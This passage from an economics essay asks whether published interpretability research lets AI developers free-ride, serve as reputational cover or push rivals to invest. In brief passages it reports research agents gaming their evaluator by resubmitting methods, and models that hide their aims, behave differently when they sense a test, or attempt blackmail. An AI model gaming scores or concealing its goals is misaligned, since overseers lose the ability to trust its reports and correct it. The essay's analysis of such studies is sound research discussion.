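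The cost also grows with the size of the model. Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger autoencoders to reach the same accuracy, and that on GPT-4 the amount of text needed to finish training grew with roughly the 0.65th power of the number of features. Ten times as many features would then need about 4.5 times as much text, and about 45 times as much computing power if each token also takes ten times as much work to process. Even with 16 million features, when the researchers ran GPT-4 on the autoencoder's reconstruction of its activations, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

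These costs are a serious obstacle for a university, and Lieberum and colleagues give them as a reason for releasing Gemma Scope. They matter much less to OpenAI or Anthropic. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and today's frontier models take far more computing power to train, so a fifth of GPT-3's training compute is a small part of a frontier developer's budget. Some interpretability methods are also much cheaper than autoencoders. Lieberum and colleagues cite probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect one property in a model's activations, and steering vectors, which researchers add to the activations to push the model's behaviour in one direction. The assumption that published work is nearly free to use is closer to the truth for these methods.

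### Learning from research by doing research

The cost of skilled staff may matter more than the cost of computing. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) use the term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argue that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows, which depends on the research it has done. Recognising value is hard. For example, when Google DeepMind's team announced its second suite, it also said that it had given basic research on tools like sparse autoencoders a lower priority. A company with no interpretability researchers of its own would struggle to decide whether to copy the suite or the change in priorities.

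In Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, the same idea appears as a formula. A firm's total knowledge is

M + γ × (θS + T)

where M is the firm's own research, S is the research of its competitors, θ is the share of that research that leaks out, and T is knowledge from outside the industry, such as university research. γ is the fraction of all this outside knowledge that the firm can absorb, and it rises with M. If γ were fixed, outside knowledge would simply replace some of the firm's own, as it does for developers B and C in the public-good model. Because γ rises with M, the firm's own research brings a second return, which is larger when there is more outside knowledge to absorb. Cohen and Levinthal show that spillovers can therefore raise an industry's total research spending, contrary to the traditional result.

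The second return is largest when outside knowledge is hard to learn. If anyone can use a competitor's method straight away, γ is high however little research the firm does, so the firm has less reason to keep a research team. Anthropic released code and an interactive demonstration with the Jacobian lens, which made the lens more likely to be used but may also have given competitors less reason to employ people who could have worked out the method from the paper.

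Cohen and Levinthal studied 1,719 business units of American manufacturers between 1975 and 1977. They compared each unit's research spending, as a share of its sales, with survey answers about its industry, including how well firms could protect their inventions from imitators. In two groups of industries, units spent more on research where spillovers were greater. Cohen and Levinthal conclude that the incentive to learn may sometimes outweigh the loss from imitation, but they say this result does not directly test their model. They also did not measure how well firms absorbed outside knowledge. The study modestly supports the idea that free-riding has a limit, but it only weakly supports applying that idea to AI companies fifty years later.

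Their argument about timing may be more relevant to AI developers. Absorptive capacity builds on itself, so a firm that doesn't invest early in a field may be unable to enter it later. A developer that leaves interpretability to Anthropic for three years saves three years of salaries, but if Anthropic then stops publishing, the developer has no team to continue the work and few people who could recruit a good one.

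### When publication raises a rival's spending

Take developer B from the earlier example, and suppose that published knowledge is worth nothing to B unless it puts in some effort of its own. K is the amount of published knowledge, a is B's effort, and each unit of effort costs 1. B's benefit is

3 ln(1 + Ka)

so another unit of effort is worth 3K/(1 + Ka). B keeps going until this equals 1, which gives a = 3 − 1/K. B makes an effort of 1 when K is 0.5, of 2 when K is 1, and of 2.83 when K is 6. Each increase in what others publish leads B to spend more, because effort and knowledge multiply each other. If K is below 1/3, B does nothing, since the published methods are too weak to be worth applying.

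In the earlier example, B's own work added to what others published. Its benefit was 3 ln(K + a), so B did only enough research to bring the total to 3. Cohen and Levinthal's formula gives cases in between. For example, if B's research adds to its knowledge directly and also lets it absorb a fraction a/(1 + a) of what others publish, its benefit is 3 ln(a + K × a/(1 + a)).

| Published knowledge (K) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 6 |
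|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's spending if its work simply adds to K | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 0 |
| B's spending if its work also helps it absorb K | 3 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| B's spending if K is useless without its own effort | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.8 |

In the middle row, publication still lowers B's spending, but never below about 1.3, however much others publish. When K is 6, B spends 1.7 and ends up with 5.5 units of knowledge, compared with 3 if nobody published. In this version, absorptive capacity limits free-riding but does not reverse it. Reversing it takes conditions closer to those in the bottom row, where published knowledge has no value to a company that does no work of its own.

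A developer that reads a published recipe for training sparse autoencoders learns nothing about its own model until it pays to train them, and without the recipe it might not try. A general finding is easier to free-ride on. For example, a developer that reads that models often represent the fact that they are being tested can design better tests without studying its own model's internals.

The bottom row, however, assumes that B cannot produce K itself. If B had been funding research into new methods, and Anthropic's papers raised K from 1 to 6, B would spend 0.83 more on applying methods but might close its programme for inventing them. Its total spending could therefore rise or fall. The example shows that publication can increase a competitor's spending on applying methods while reducing its spending on inventing them.

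### What other industries suggest

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, tried to measure how much firms gain and lose from other firms' research. A firm's research can help another firm by adding to what both know, or hurt it by taking its customers, and a simple comparison mixes the two effects. To separate them, the economists studied several hundred American firms using data from 1981 to 2001. They identified firms working on similar technology by the kinds of patents they held, and firms competing for the same customers by their sales in each industry. IBM and Intel, for example, worked on similar technology but sold mostly different products. To check that research caused the effects, the economists used changes in federal and state tax credits, which altered firms' research spending for reasons unrelated to their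 prospects.

A firm's market value rose when firms with similar technology did more research, and fell when its product-market rivals did. The gains outweighed the losses overall. An extra dollar of research brought society an estimated return of about 55%, including about 21% for the firm that paid for it. This supports Arrow's prediction that firms invest too little in research.

In the same data, Bloom and colleagues found some evidence that firms did more research when their product-market rivals did more, which is the opposite of free-riding, although this evidence was less robust than their findings about market value. The results suggest that large spillovers and underinvestment can exist without rivals cutting their research. But the study covers research of all kinds, most of it intended to produce something to sell. A firm has to respond to a rival's better product or lose customers,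 whereas an AI developer may feel no such pressure when a rival gains a better understanding of its own model, unless customers or governments start to ask about that understanding.

### Finding methods and applying them

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*, pointed out that public goods differ in how individual contributions combine. In the standard model they add up. In a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts, as when several batteries fire at one incoming missile and a single hit is enough. In a weakest-link good, only the smallest counts. Hirshleifer's example was a low-lying island where each landowner builds the sea wall on his own property, so the sea comes in wherever the wall is lowest. Free-riding tends to be worst for best-shot goods, because everyone can leave the job to whoever is best placed to do it. It mostly disappears for weakest-link goods,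 because a neighbour's high wall doesn't make up for a low one.

Interpretability methods are much like best-shot goods. Once Anthropic has published a good lens, little is lost if Google DeepMind never builds a slightly worse one. Research is uncertain, though, so several attempts are better than one. If three teams each had an independent 30% chance of finding a reliable test for hidden aims, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 66%. If two of them stopped because the third was working on it, the chance would fall to 30%.

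Each developer has to apply published interpretability methods to its own models. OpenAI's audit of GPT-4o doesn't check Claude, and a disaster caused by one developer's model could harm everyone. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues warn that companies may underinvest in safety because they can benefit from others' investments. That is a fair description of research into new methods, but it applies much less to checking a particular model.

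With a weakest-link good, everyone's protection is only as good as the least careful developer's effort. Suppose the three developers from the earlier example, A, B and C, value protection at 6, 3 and 2. C will not go beyond 2 units. A would pay for 6 if that bought 6 units of protection, but its extra effort is wasted while C stops at 2, so A stops there too. If A publishes tools that halve the cost of applying the methods, C can reach 4 units for the same spending of 2, and it becomes worthwhile for A and B to do the same. Protection doubles, while total spending stays at 6. A real developer would also want to know about its own model whatever its competitors did, so A would probably go further than C. Even so, when protection depends on applying the methods, a publisher can do the most good by making them cheap for the least interested developer, and spending figures may not show the benefit.

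### Whether AI agents make application cheap

This section's reply to free-riding depends on the assumption that applying published research takes a lot of money or skilled people. AI agents that do safety research may change that. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published by Anthropic in August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to try to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small open model on one GPU, and received a score from a separate evaluator. It then tried again, using what the other agents had found.

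The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect score, and they improved results on tests the agents had never seen. On the seven problems for which the researchers also collected human proposals, the agents' best method beat the best proposal. The 28 people who wrote the proposals had experience in AI safety and up to eight hours each, but they could not revise their ideas after seeing results, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

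The agents relied heavily on published work, which is the most important detail for the free-riding argument. For flattery, 98% of their methods used one published technique. For jailbreaks, they combined ordinary safety training with a published method, drawn from interpretability research, for editing the internal direction that controls whether a model refuses. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from the flattery experiment, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%, though this compares only one run with the review and one without. The agents were doing much of what Cohen and Levinthal thought a firm needed its own researchers for. If that holds up, a developer could get absorptive capacity by hiring agents by the hour, and would have less reason to maintain a team just to keep up with what others publish. Anthropic has also released the software that runs the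 agents, so a competitor doesn't have to build it.

Making published research cheaper to apply does not necessarily reduce a competitor's spending. If published knowledge is useless without effort, and agents cut the cost of each unit of B's effort to a tenth, B's best choice at K = 6 rises from 2.8 units of effort to almost 30. Its spending rises slightly, from 2.8 to 3. At K = 0.2, B goes from no effort to 25 units and spends 2.5. But these figures assume that B always finds more worthwhile ways to apply the research. A developer that wants only a fixed list of checks before each release would spend less. A list that takes 1,000 hours of work would cost $4,000 in agent time instead of $150,000 in salaries.

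So far the result applies only partly to interpretability. The agents could improve quickly because every attempt got a score, and Chen and colleagues say that their findings may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Lieberum and colleagues report that there is no agreed way to measure an autoencoder's quality. An agent's claim that a model has no hidden aims would be even harder to score, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of cases, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Chen and colleagues caught this by having Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that ran the agents, review their transcripts. They warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection could manipulate the evaluation itself.

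The $4 an hour also covers only the cost of running Claude, not the GPUs or the storage for petabytes of activations. Agents are therefore likely to reduce a competitor's need for skilled staff sooner than its computing costs, and sooner for work with a clear score than for judging whether a model can be trusted. A developer that replaced its interpretability team with agents today could probably apply many published methods, but it would have few people left who could spot the agents' mistakes.

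## Published safety research as reputational cover

A company can benefit from interpretability research without learning anything from it, because the research makes AI developers look careful. Critics use "safetywashing" for work that a company presents as evidence of safety but that does little to reduce risk. When they apply the term to interpretability papers, they often treat three claims that need different evidence as one.

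One claim is that competitors see Anthropic's papers as marketing. If OpenAI's managers think a paper about Claude exists to sell Claude, they may feel no duty to match it. Another claim is that competitors use research as cover for investing little themselves. A company might tell a regulator that the field is making good progress, or publish a few low-effort papers, instead of running a serious research programme. The last claim is that Anthropic might use its own papers to excuse how fast it builds more powerful models.

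The claim that published safety research is marketing looks weak, at least where researchers are concerned. Researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI have replicated some of Anthropic's findings and built on its methods, which they would be unlikely to do if they saw the work as advertising. But researchers don't set budgets, and an executive could admire the science and still see no reason to fund more of it.

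Publishing safety research as reputational cover lowers a competitor's spending only if someone was pressing it to spend. Suppose a large customer would insist on a $10 million interpretability programme but accepts $1 million worth of papers because it can't tell the difference. The papers then cut the competitor's spending by $9 million. Without that pressure, the competitor would have spent nothing, so the papers raise its spending by $1 million, though they may still mislead people.

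When a developer uses its published safety research as an excuse, the effect on competitors is less direct. If the public accepts that a developer may build AI as fast as it likes as long as it publishes safety research, competitors can meet that standard with little investment.

### What makes a signal believable

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) explained when an action can reveal something outsiders cannot see. In his example, workers are worth either 1 or 2 to an employer, who can't tell them apart. A level of education y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a set level, y*, and 1 to everyone else.

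Reaching the required education level, y*, raises a worker's pay by 1. It costs less productive workers y*, so they don't bother if y* is above 1. It costs more productive workers y*/2, so they do it if y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, even though the education teaches nobody anything useful. If education cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

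*Undermining Mental Proof* (2024), a paper on how AI affects cooperation, states that an action works as a signal only if faking it has a real net cost, after subtracting any benefit. The findings of interpretability research benefit a developer that wants to understand its models, but not one that wants only the reputation.

Suppose the reputation is worth $5 million a year, and a serious developer recovers 70 cents in useful knowledge for every dollar it spends. A $10 million programme would cost that developer $3 million net, leaving it $2 million better off. A developer that cared only about reputation and recovered no useful knowledge would lose $5 million on the same programme. If earning the reputation required a programme of any size between $5 million and about $16.7 million, only the serious developer would gain from running it.

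This assumes that outsiders can see how big a programme is, but they mostly see papers. If a developer could make a $2 million programme look like a $10 million one, it would pay 20 cents for each apparent dollar, less than the 30 cents the serious developer pays after subtracting its benefit. No minimum programme size would then distinguish the two developers.

AI may make this worse. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024) gives the example of a professor who recommends students to an employer. When an AI assistant cuts the effort of writing a strong letter from 4 units to 1, the employer considers the letter only one time in six and hires students less often, and the professor is worse off too. If AI agents could produce a plausible interpretability paper for a few thousand dollars, readers would have reason to rely less on all such papers, including the good ones.

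Spence's argument also depends on employers learning how productive people are after hiring them and correcting their beliefs. A customer who picks a developer for its interpretability work will almost never find out whether the work made the model safer, so a mistaken belief could last for years. Spence's job applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, but frontier AI developers can build one because there are few of them and they publish often. If one exaggerated a result, readers would doubt its next one.

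### Which publications pass the test

Research on greenwashing, the environmental counterpart of safetywashing, separates costly actions from cheap ones. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026) lists refitting a factory and closing a coal boiler among the costly ones, since they take money the company can't get back. Endorsing a voluntary framework or publishing a net-zero pledge costs little, whatever the company's environmental record. Interpretability publications vary in cost between these extremes.

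| What the developer does | Cost to a developer that wants only the reputation | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes a small study of an open-weight model | Low | Yes, by repeating it |
| Publishes a study of its own private model | Moderate, since it needs a capable team | Only in part |
| Releases a large set of trained tools | High | Yes |
| Delays a product because of an interpretability finding | Highest | Only if it announced the rule beforehand |

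Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope suites belong in the third row. A company that only wanted to look careful would be unlikely to pay for them. But because they cover only the open Gemma models, they show that the company has a capable team and reveal much less about how thoroughly it examines Gemini. Outsiders can generally check interpretability work best when the model's weights are public, and the weights of the most capable commercial models are private.

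*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) describes a similar problem across safety research. It covers published claims about highly capable models when those claims could influence regulation or purchasing, including claims that a developer's tests were good enough to justify a release. It reports that reproducibility failures are concentrated among the most consequential claims. A developer's assurance that its private model has no hidden aims would be among the most consequential claims it could make, and among the hardest to reproduce.

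### Interpretability in release decisions

Delaying a product meets Spence's condition better than publishing a paper does, because a developer in a hurry to sell loses more from each month of delay than a patient one. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gave an example in a 2023 report on costly signals in AI. Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similarly capable product, and so bore a cost it could not recover.

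Some developers now include interpretability findings in system cards, the documents they publish with a new model to describe its abilities and risks. Anthropic's September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported an experiment much like the one with the Jacobian lens, in which suppressing signs of test awareness made the model misbehave more often in some scenarios. This is stronger evidence of serious work than a study of an old open model, because it concerns a product on sale and the result is unflattering. However, Anthropic released the model, so the card does not show that an interpretability finding could stop a release.

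To show that its safety research affects release decisions, a developer would have to state beforehand which findings would delay a release. It might promise, for example, not to release a model that attempts blackmail in more than 5% of a fixed set of scenarios when researchers suppress its awareness of being tested. This promise would be easy to keep for a developer whose models behave well and much harder for one whose models do not.

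University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts Anthropic's best-known decision to withhold a model. In April 2026, the company published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected partners, because the model was so capable at cybersecurity. Testers can find that kind of ability by giving a model hacking tasks, without looking inside it. The decision is evidence that Anthropic will give up some sales for safety, but it is little evidence of the role interpretability plays.

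### The chemical industry's shared reputation

Researchers have studied the American chemical industry to measure how far companies use a shared reputation for care as cover. An accident in 1984 at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed chemical companies in general. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. Member companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress. The programme did not require anyone outside the industry to check that progress, and the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

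King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared members of a self-regulation programme with non-members, using the toxic emissions reports that the American government collects from factories. The study covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. The programme had 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated normal emissions for a facility of each size and type, and measured how far each facility was above or below that estimate.

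Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. After the programme started, members improved more slowly than non-members. From 1990, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the members' rate rose by less than 2. The difference in relative performance was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with its own record, so they were more confident that membership had not helped than that it had done harm.

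They suggest that a common standard can act as a "smoke screen". If careless and careful companies all display the same badge, outsiders can't direct pressure at the careless ones. The badge also protects members after an accident, because they can say they were following accepted practice. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes the underlying problems as adverse selection, in which the worst performers have the most to gain from joining, and moral hazard, in which members make less effort once protected.

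The result has other possible explanations. Members might have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier at the start. They might also have made the easy improvements already. The statistical models explain only a small part of the variation between companies, and King and Lenox warn against drawing general conclusions from a single programme.

King and Lenox contrasted this with the American nuclear industry, whose own safety body was backed by a government regulator. The safety body twice passed its assessment of a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They concluded that effective self-regulation may need sanctions from informed outsiders.

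Measuring whether Responsible Care worked seems to have helped improve it. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of the programme says the industry had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with independent checks. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says a federal government report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in helping the programme achieve its promise.

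The comparison between AI and the chemical industry's Responsible Care program is closest when a company cites the field's progress as though it were its own, and weaker for individual papers. Every member of Responsible Care got the same badge, but an interpretability paper has its developer's name on it, so publication can help outsiders tell developers apart. There were also far more chemical companies than there are frontier AI developers, which made it easier for any one of them to go unnoticed. AI also has no equivalent of the chemical industry's emissions data, so researchers have no agreed measure for testing whether developers that publish more interpretability research build safer models.

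### When capability passes for safety

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in a narrower, testable sense, to mean passing off an improvement in general capability as an improvement in safety. The paper combines the results of 26 chat models on twelve standard capability tests, such as maths problems and exam questions, into one score that captures about 71% of the variation between models. It then measures how closely the ranking of models on each safety benchmark follows the ranking on that score.

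Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they tested correlated closely with models' general capabilities. The correlation was 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 82% for a test of everyday moral knowledge. They compare this with the 81.5% correlation between the maths sections of the two main American college entrance exams, which are meant to measure much the same thing. A developer could therefore train a bigger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise, and announce progress on safety.

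On other benchmarks, scores for resisting jailbreaks had a low correlation with capability, and more capable models were more likely to flatter users by repeating their opinions. The safety score for avoiding this flattery had a −67% correlation with capability.

Ren and colleagues left research on the inner workings of models out of their study because it had no well-established benchmarks. Without an agreed score, a developer could not inflate its interpretability results by training a bigger model, but it also had no standard way to demonstrate progress. One cause of safetywashing that they describe does apply to interpretability. People tend to count work as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it. A paper explaining how a model does arithmetic could be counted this way even if its main use was to improve the model's arithmetic.

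The 2024 figures come from older models, such as Llama 3, and newer models might produce different correlations. *Intent Laundering* (2026) also exposes weaknesses in safety-testing datasets. The research team shared its findings with the affected developers and worked with them to make their products safer. The developers' cooperation is a good sign, since a company interested only in appearances would have had less reason to cooperate.

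### Critics of Anthropic and the replies

In May 2024, the safety researcher Stephen Casper, who writes as scasper, published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders would achieve. After the paper appeared, he praised its experiments in *EIS XIII* but said that it had fallen short of his expectations, and that he was beginning to think Anthropic's approach to interpretability might be better explained by safetywashing than by practical safety work. He wanted evidence that the methods were useful for something.

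A commenter on *EIS XIII* thought this was "a bit strong", arguing that it was important to know whether the methods worked on larger models and that eye-catching results help build interest in the field. OpenAI's researchers cited the paper a month later in their own work on sparse autoencoders, which supports that reply. A paper can improve a company's image and still be useful research, so evidence that Anthropic benefits from its papers does not show that they are cover.

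The more general criticism is that Anthropic treats safety as a brand. In *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, says that holding back a model supports the company's "safety first" image while preventing experts from checking its claims. She adds that Anthropic did not compare the model with existing security tools or report its rate of false alarms. Another expert, Ajder, replies that the claims seem substantial and that he does not see the decision as "security theatre". Khlaaf's point about checking is the stronger part of her argument, because it would hold even if Anthropic's motives were entirely good.

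In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Khlaaf also says Anthropic is dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. She objects that the company has always focused on possible future catastrophes at the expense of current harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors. This criticism is partly a disagreement about which risks matter most, and it could apply even to an entirely sincere developer. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes Anthropic's defence work, cybersecurity position and policy advocacy as parts of one safety narrative that strengthens the company's market position.

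None of this criticism is specifically about interpretability papers, and Anthropic's own statements make those papers a poor excuse for developing AI quickly. Amodei writes in his essay on interpretability that AI as a whole is ahead of efforts to understand it. According to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company's stock market prospectus warns that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". The warning carries some weight because companies can be sued for misleading investors, although the same threat encourages them to list every risk they can think of.

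Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei believes what he says but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern. Amodei has proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and has committed Anthropic to doing so. Karpf replies that such monitoring fails unless a government enforces it. He argues that evaluators who earn far less than the staff beside them will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and he compares the arrangement to the accountants Arthur Andersen and their client Enron. Embedded evaluators might therefore lose their independence. Karpf's objection resembles King and Lenox's conclusion about the chemical industry.

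### How to tell cover from investment

The number of papers is a poor measure of investment in interpretability, because a company seeking cover would publish more of them. Staff and computing power are better measures. If a competitor's interpretability papers doubled after Anthropic's July release while its team and computing budget stayed the same, it would be reasonable to suspect that the papers were cover. If the team grew but published no more than before, the company would probably be doing the work for its own use. Developers rarely publish these figures, but an outside evaluator or a regulator could ask for them.

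Which model a developer studies also matters. If it wants to understand the model it sells, it will study that one and sometimes find things that embarrass it. It can avoid that risk and still look careful by studying only small open models, though a serious developer might also study them so that others can repeat the work.

Another test is whether the findings lead to changes. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts defends the field against the charge that it is unhelpful, and calls for methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement. Developers could report how many times an interpretability finding led them to retrain a model, add a safeguard or delay a release. A count of zero over several years would suggest that the research was either reputational cover or not yet useful, though outsiders would find it hard to tell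 which.

A blind test would better distinguish serious research programmes from those used as cover. An independent body could plant hidden aims in a set of models and ask each developer's team to find them, once with interpretability tools and once without. A serious programme should do better with the tools, or at least be willing to find out that it doesn't. The test would need to be fairly large. A gap between 8 of 10 planted aims found with the tools and 5 of another 10 found without them could easily be luck, whereas a gap between 32 of 40 and 20 of 40 very unlikely would be. A developer using its papers as cover would have the most to lose from taking part, so agreeing to the test and to the publication of its results would be a signal of the kind Spence described.

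## How publication can push competitors to invest more

A company can use safety papers to deflect criticism only because job candidates, customers and governments care whether it takes safety seriously. Those same people can press it to do more. Amodei has argued for years that Anthropic's example creates this pressure, leading competitors to build their own interpretability programmes instead of relying on Anthropic's.

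### Amodei's account of the race to the top

In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from November 2024, Amodei gives interpretability as his first example of the race to the top. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, led one of the company's early teams on the subject, and Anthropic published the results for three or four years while they had no commercial use. Other companies then took up interpretability, some because the work inspired them and some because they did not want to look less responsible. When recruits chose Anthropic over other companies, Amodei also asked them to tell those companies why, and he says interpretability teams soon appeared elsewhere. He accepts that this took away Anthropic's competitive advantage, and says the company then had to find something else that others weren't doing.

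A few months later, in CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he described Anthropic's research on understanding models as a public good, published so that others could benefit. Economists expect public goods to attract free-riders, but Amodei expects competitors to respond by doing similar research themselves. He could be right if doing the research gives competitors something that reading it doesn't, such as a better reputation among the researchers they want to hire.

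Amodei extends the argument to safety in general in two 2026 essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he described the aim as getting AI companies to compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he explained that in the race to the top, a company shows by example that a responsible practice is possible, and "market-like forces" then spread it through the industry. The phrase does not mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He compares these forces to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and thinks people underestimate them because they work through many separate decisions.

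The history of interpretability only partly fits this account. Amodei himself recalls in his 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, that Olah worked on mechanistic interpretability at Google and then at OpenAI before Anthropic existed. Both companies therefore had some of this research before Anthropic could set an example, and OpenAI lost Olah when he left to help found Anthropic. Some of what Amodei saw as imitation may have been competitors rebuilding what they had lost. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach similarly questions whether competitors that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic were following its example, since regulators were pressing all the companies at once.

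Amodei nevertheless describes several ways one developer's work could raise another's spending, and these differ in how much the first developer has to publish.

| Source of pressure | Why a competitor would spend more | What Anthropic has to make public |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | To hire researchers who want an employer with an interpretability team | Enough results to be known for the work |
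| Customers | To keep buyers who need explanations of a model's decisions | A product that gives explanations |
| Press | To avoid looking careless beside Anthropic | A result that reporters can describe |
| Legislators and auditors | To meet a requirement | The method, and evidence that it works |
| Proof that a method works | Because its own project is now a safer bet | The method and the results |
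| Commercial threat | To avoid losing business to a product it cannot copy | Only that the product exists or is coming |

### Recruitment

Amodei's strongest claim is about recruitment. He writes in Part 2 that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. He says that once a few of them tell other companies this, those companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail".

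Publication could push a competitor to invest even where the free-riding argument is strongest. Suppose an interpretability team would cost a competitor $10 million a year, and its findings would be worth only $6 million because the company can already read Anthropic's. The company wouldn't fund the team for its findings alone. But suppose the team also attracts ten researchers the company would otherwise have lost, each worth $1 million a year more to it than the person it would have hired instead. The team is now worth $16 million. Anthropic's papers lower the value of the findings but not the value of the ten researchers, who want to work at a company that does the research.

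Publication helps a developer recruit because it is how candidates hear about the work. Many researchers also want to publish, so a developer that kept its findings secret would find it harder to attract them. But papers can impress candidates without the code or the trained tools, so a developer could get most of the recruiting effect from papers alone.

The weak point is that candidates may not give their real reasons. Mowshowitz, replying to Part 2 in December 2026, called the dynamic "cool" but worried that people who want a job at Anthropic will praise whatever practice they think will show they fit in. The companies they turn down would then overestimate how much that practice matters to recruits. Suppose 10 of 100 recruits came for interpretability, and 45 of the others said in their interviews that it was important to them. If Amodei asked everyone who had mentioned it to tell competitors,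 they would hear it from 55 people, only 10 of whom had joined for that reason.

A false impression would still raise a competitor's spending until the company noticed that its new team was not attracting more candidates. Mowshowitz himself thinks the effects are usually good. The exaggeration therefore casts more doubt on how long the extra spending would last than on whether it would happen. A competitor could check whether the team helps recruiting by comparing how many of its offers candidates accept before and after it expands the team.

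A shortage of researchers may be a bigger limit. If few people can do this research, companies competing to hire them mostly raise one another's costs. Suppose 100 people have the skills and earn $1 million each. If competition raises pay by 50%, and each 10% rise in pay brings about 2% more people into the field, the number of researchers will grow by about 8%, to 108, while the total wage bill will grow by about 63%, from $100 million to $163 million.

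Over time, higher pay should persuade more students to train in interpretability, and Amodei's 2025 essay encourages academics to join the field because much of the work doesn't need huge computing resources. Moving researchers between companies can also be useful, because every developer has to examine its own models. A researcher who leaves a team of 50 for a company with no interpretability researchers may do more good there. Still, not all of the $63 million should be counted as new research.

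### Customers and the press

A mortgage lender that must explain its decisions could directly push Anthropic's competitors to invest in interpretability. If Anthropic offers a model with usable explanations, the lender can ask OpenAI for the same and take its business elsewhere if OpenAI doesn't provide it. Amodei said in the 2024 interview that Anthropic was only running early trials of commercial uses. In Part 2 he makes a weaker claim about customers than about recruits, writing that a similar dynamic "sometimes" occurs with customers or the media.

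Customers can exert this pressure without reading a paper, as long as they have a product that explains its decisions and some reason to trust the explanations. Publication helps with trust because outside researchers can test the method, and buyers may also learn from it that such a product is possible. A company could create much of the remaining pressure with a method it kept private.

Customers can also push the other way. In an October 2026 reply to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei writes that Anthropic's safeguards against biological misuse also block many legitimate requests, and that competitors sometimes advertise their more permissive models to the customers this annoys. Interpretability research is less likely to drive customers away because studying a model doesn't block anyone's request. But a developer that delayed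 a product because of an interpretability finding could lose customers who didn't want to wait.

Research needs something people can understand to get press attention, and Anthropic has been good at providing it. In 2024 it found the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, turned it up, and briefly let the public talk to the altered model. Whatever people asked, the model brought the conversation back to the bridge. Amodei called the release "half a joke", but it showed that researchers could find a concept inside a model and change the model's behaviour by adjusting it.

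A competitor that wants similar press coverage has reason to fund a memorable demonstration, which costs far less than a serious programme. Reporters are unlikely to distinguish a company that checks every model before release from one that studied a single model for an article. Press attention probably does more to prompt companies to start a team than to expand one.

### Legislators and auditors

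Publication is close to essential for pressure from legislators and auditors, because a legislator cannot sensibly require a test that nobody has shown to work, and an auditor cannot ask a company to use a method that its competitor keeps secret. Amodei argued in a 2025 essay that interpretability was too immature for governments to mandate, because it wasn't clear what a law should ask for. He preferred a rule requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from one another, and the public could see which were behaving more responsibly.

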